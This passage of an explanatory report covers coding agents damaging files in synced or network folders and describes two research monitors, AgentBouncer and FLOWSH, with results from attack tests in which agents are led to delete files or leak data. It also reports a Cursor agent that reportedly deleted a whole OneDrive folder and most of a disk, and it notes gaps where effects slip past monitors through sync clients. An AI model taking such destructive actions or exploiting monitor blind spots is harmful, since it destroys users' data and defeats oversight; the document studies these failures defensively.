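Suppose Ana's Windows PC has these five folders:

- `C:\Work\drafts` is an ordinary folder.
- `C:\Users\Ana\OneDrive\Documents` syncs with OneDrive.
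- `N:\` is an NFS share on an office server.
- `R:\` is a cloud storage account that Ana has mounted with rclone. Windows has no FUSE of its own, so rclone uses WinFsp, an add-on with a similar interface.
- `C:\Work\current` is a junction to the synced Documents folder.

The table shows the results to expect from the documentation. The last row gives the main weakness of each test.

| Folder | Final path | Drive type | Placeholder attributes | Registered sync folder |
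|---|---|---|---|---|
| `drafts` | Unchanged | Fixed | None | No |
| `Documents` | Unchanged | Fixed | Only on online-only files | Yes |
| `N:\` | May show the server's name | Remote | None | No |
| `R:\` | Unchanged | Usually fixed | None | No |
| `current` | The path of `Documents` | Fixed | Only on online-only files | Yes, if the program tests the final path |
| *What the test misses* | Mounts and syncing | Syncing, and remote storage that looks like a local disk | Synced files that are fully on the disk | Network drives, and clients that don't register |

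The results for `drafts` and `R:\` are the same in every column, even though deleting a file from `drafts` changes one disk and deleting one from `R:\` removes it from the cloud account. On Linux, the type test would at least show that the rclone folder uses FUSE, but a Dropbox folder would look like `drafts` in all four tests unless the program also read Dropbox's settings.

A folder may be remote even if no test detects it, so a harness can rely on a positive result more than on a negative one. If any test finds a remote folder, the harness could refuse the command, stage its changes or warn the user. The harness also has to test every folder the command enters, because testing only `C:\Work` would find an ordinary local folder and miss the junction inside it.

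### Judging each system call

Tests before a command can't show what a script will do once it starts. Two research systems from November 2026 monitor commands as they run. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe a Linux program that can refuse individual system calls:

1. The kernel pauses a system call from one of the agent's tools and passes it to AgentBouncer.
2. AgentBouncer looks for an earlier decision or a fixed rule that covers the request. Its default set has 60 rules, all of which allow something common, such as running the system's own programs.
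3. If it finds none, it sends the request to a language model called the arbiter, together with the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason.
4. AgentBouncer then lets the call proceed or returns a permission error.

The arbiter considers whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. It should refuse an unsafe operation however useful it seems. If the need is unclear, it should allow the operation only when it is confident that no harm will follow. For example, it would not let an agent updating a README file change the user's shell settings, but it would allow the change if that were the agent's task.

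Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks. They combined 85 harmful goals, such as deleting system files or sending out private data, with four ways of making an agent pursue them while it fixed ordinary software bugs. The attacks succeeded 99% of the time without protection and 11% of the time with AgentBouncer. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved actions that weren't clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

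AgentBouncer hardly affected the agent's ordinary work. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 73% of the bugs with AgentBouncer and 71% without it. AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of the calls failed as a result, because many programs can work without the refused operation. For example, `ls` prints a user's number if it can't look up the name.

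The average run took 108 seconds instead of 60, and the cost of the language models rose by 38%, or about a third of a cent. A typical run involved about 28,000 decisions, and the arbiter made fewer than eight of them. When the researchers removed the arbiter and refused everything the fixed rules didn't cover, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of the bugs.

Acting before the operation also mattered. AgentSentinel, an earlier system that Joos and Pradel tested for comparison, examines events after they happen and kills the process responsible. In 24 attacks, it killed the process only after all the damage was done.

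AgentBouncer might help with some of the accidents in earlier sections. In the case of the family photos, an arbiter could have detected that deleting a photo didn't fit the user's request, even though the command was in a script. This is a guess, because the experiment tested attacks in isolated containers, not accidents with people's documents.

A large folder would also be slow to check file by file. The arbiter takes 3.3 seconds per decision, so 15,000 photos would take almost 14 hours. To avoid this, the arbiter can extend an approval to a whole folder, but then one wrong decision could expose every photo in it. Its instructions advise against folder-wide approval when the folder also holds unrelated or sensitive files.

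Like any monitor of the agent's own processes, AgentBouncer misses what a sync client does afterwards. Joos and Pradel acknowledge a related limit, which is that a step may not look unsafe if its effect comes only after the agent's run. A harness could add the results of the four tests to the arbiter's instructions, so that the arbiter at least has the information that a deletion will sync. Nobody appears to have tested this.

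### Following information through a command

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that tracks where a command's information comes from and where it may go. Each file and website has a two-part label that records whether the source is trusted and who may read the data.

While a command runs, FLOWSH combines the labels of everything the command reads. The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read it. If one file is for Ana, Ben and Carla, and another is for Ana, Carla and Dev, then only Ana and Carla may read a summary of both. In the notation that Kim and colleagues use, the label of a command *c* is:

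ℓ(*c*) = ℓ(agent's context) ⊔ ℓ(files read) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

FLOWSH identifies files by inode number instead of path, so a file has the same label when it is reached through a link.

FLOWSH stages file changes until the command ends and then checks them against its rules. It checks each network request before sending it, because it can't take a request back. If a file change breaks a rule, the user can approve or reject all of the command's changes together. The agent can ask for permission to retry a blocked network request.

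The researchers used 17 office tasks, such as planning a week from messages and a calendar, and 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. They ran each task three times with the model GPT-6.2 Sol. The table compares FLOWSH with two ordinary sandboxes when an automated approver made no mistakes. The permissive sandbox allows everything once approved, and the strict one makes the disk read-only and blocks most of the network.

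| Setup | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed office task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96% | 6.7 | 78% | 9.7 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| FLOWSH | 88% | 1.2 | 68% | 0.4 |

The researchers also built 19 attack tasks designed to overwrite protected files or leak private data. With no one available to approve actions, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attack runs in which the harmful text reached the model. But it also blocked more legitimate work, reducing the share of office tasks completed from 88% to 59%. Most of these failures followed a blocked network request or call to an outside service.

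Each shell command took 0.4 to 1 second with FLOWSH, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the permissive sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. FLOWSH also ends every background process when a command finishes, which caused 21 of its failures on Terminal-Bench.

For accidents in synced folders, the rules are a bigger problem than the speed. In the tests, FLOWSH let a command change most files in the task's own folder, even after the command had read untrusted data. It protected only certain files that can run code later, such as scripts that Git starts automatically. If the folder syncs, the rules let a command delete an ordinary document by mistake, and the sync client passes the deletion on. FLOWSH might also stop a command from sending a customer's password to a website but let it save the password in a log in the working folder. The sync client would then upload the log over its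 own connection, which FLOWSH doesn't monitor.

The test set included a task with OneDrive files, but the agent reached them through a simulated online service, not a synced folder.

The rules could cover part of this gap, because a user can set a limit for each folder. Suppose Ana shares `Budget` with 12 colleagues through a cloud account. She could set a rule that data can go into that folder without her approval only if all 12 may read it. FLOWSH would then treat the folder much like a website with 12 readers. But she would first have to know that the folder syncs and who shares it, and the four tests can show at most whether it syncs.

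The labels may not survive syncing. FLOWSH stores them in extended attributes, which are extra details attached to a file, and Borrill reports that iCloud removes many such attributes. FLOWSH runs on Linux, not Mac, but another sync service could also remove them. A file that came back from the cloud without its label would get the default label, which might be too strict or too loose.

### Where an agent should work

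The simplest precaution is to give the agent a working folder that isn't synced or on a network share. Cursor recommends this in *Cursor wiped out my hard disk*, a thread on its forum. The user had asked the agent to copy a project from GitHub into OneDrive. The agent copied the wrong project, and when the user told it to delete that copy, it reportedly deleted the whole OneDrive folder and most of the main disk.

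Cursor's staff suspected a quoting error on Windows, like the one that led an agent to delete files across another user's D: drive. They advised the user to run the agent in a folder such as `C:\dev` rather than in OneDrive, and not to let it run commands automatically in OneDrive, Documents or the root of the drive.

They explained that syncing can interfere with recovery. The user said that older versions of their folders disappeared during an attempt to restore them, and blamed Cursor. But the deletion had already removed Cursor, so OneDrive may still have been syncing the earlier deletions.

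A separate folder keeps ordinary mistakes in the project from syncing, but it wouldn't have stopped this fault. If a command deletes everything on `C:`, it also deletes the OneDrive folder there, wherever the agent was working. Protecting the synced files from such a command requires a sandbox, a separate user account without access to them, or another computer. For files on a server, a read-only share gives similar protection.

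Borrill gives a further reason to keep software projects out of iCloud. Git creates a temporary lock file while it changes a project's records. If iCloud copies that file to a second computer, Git may refuse to work there because of the lock. And if two computers change the same branch, iCloud may rename one version `main 2`, which Git doesn't look for, so the work seems to vanish. He recommends saving only an occasional copy to iCloud, as a Git bundle, which packs the whole history into one file. A conflict then produces two complete bundles and doesn't damage the project.

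When a job needs files from the cloud, the user should download and pin them before the agent starts. The backup developer who wrote to Apple reported some evidence for this. Their program kept failing to read placeholders, even after waiting five minutes and trying again, but some users found that backups worked once they downloaded the files through Finder.

Before the agent deletes any originals, it should compare their contents with those of the copies, taking the same precaution against empty files as in the legal documents case. Borrill had to compare contents to sort out his two iCloud folders because he couldn't rely on the files' dates.

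Cursor also recommends that users confirm each deletion. That can stop an obvious mistake, but people get used to approving requests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Some of those approvals will have been correct, so the approval rate doesn't show how many mistakes people miss.

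Most of these practices follow from how sync clients and file servers work, but the direct evidence for them is thin:

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Work outside synced folders and network shares | Advice from Cursor and Borrill |
| Download cloud files before bulk work | Advice, with a few users' reports that it fixed failing backups |
| Compare contents before deleting originals | Borrill's use of it on his own files, without an agent |
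| Confirm each deletion | Advice, with evidence that people approve most requests |
| Stage changes for review | Tests of YoloFS on small local projects |
| Monitor commands as they run | Tests of AgentBouncer and FLOWSH against attacks, without a sync client |
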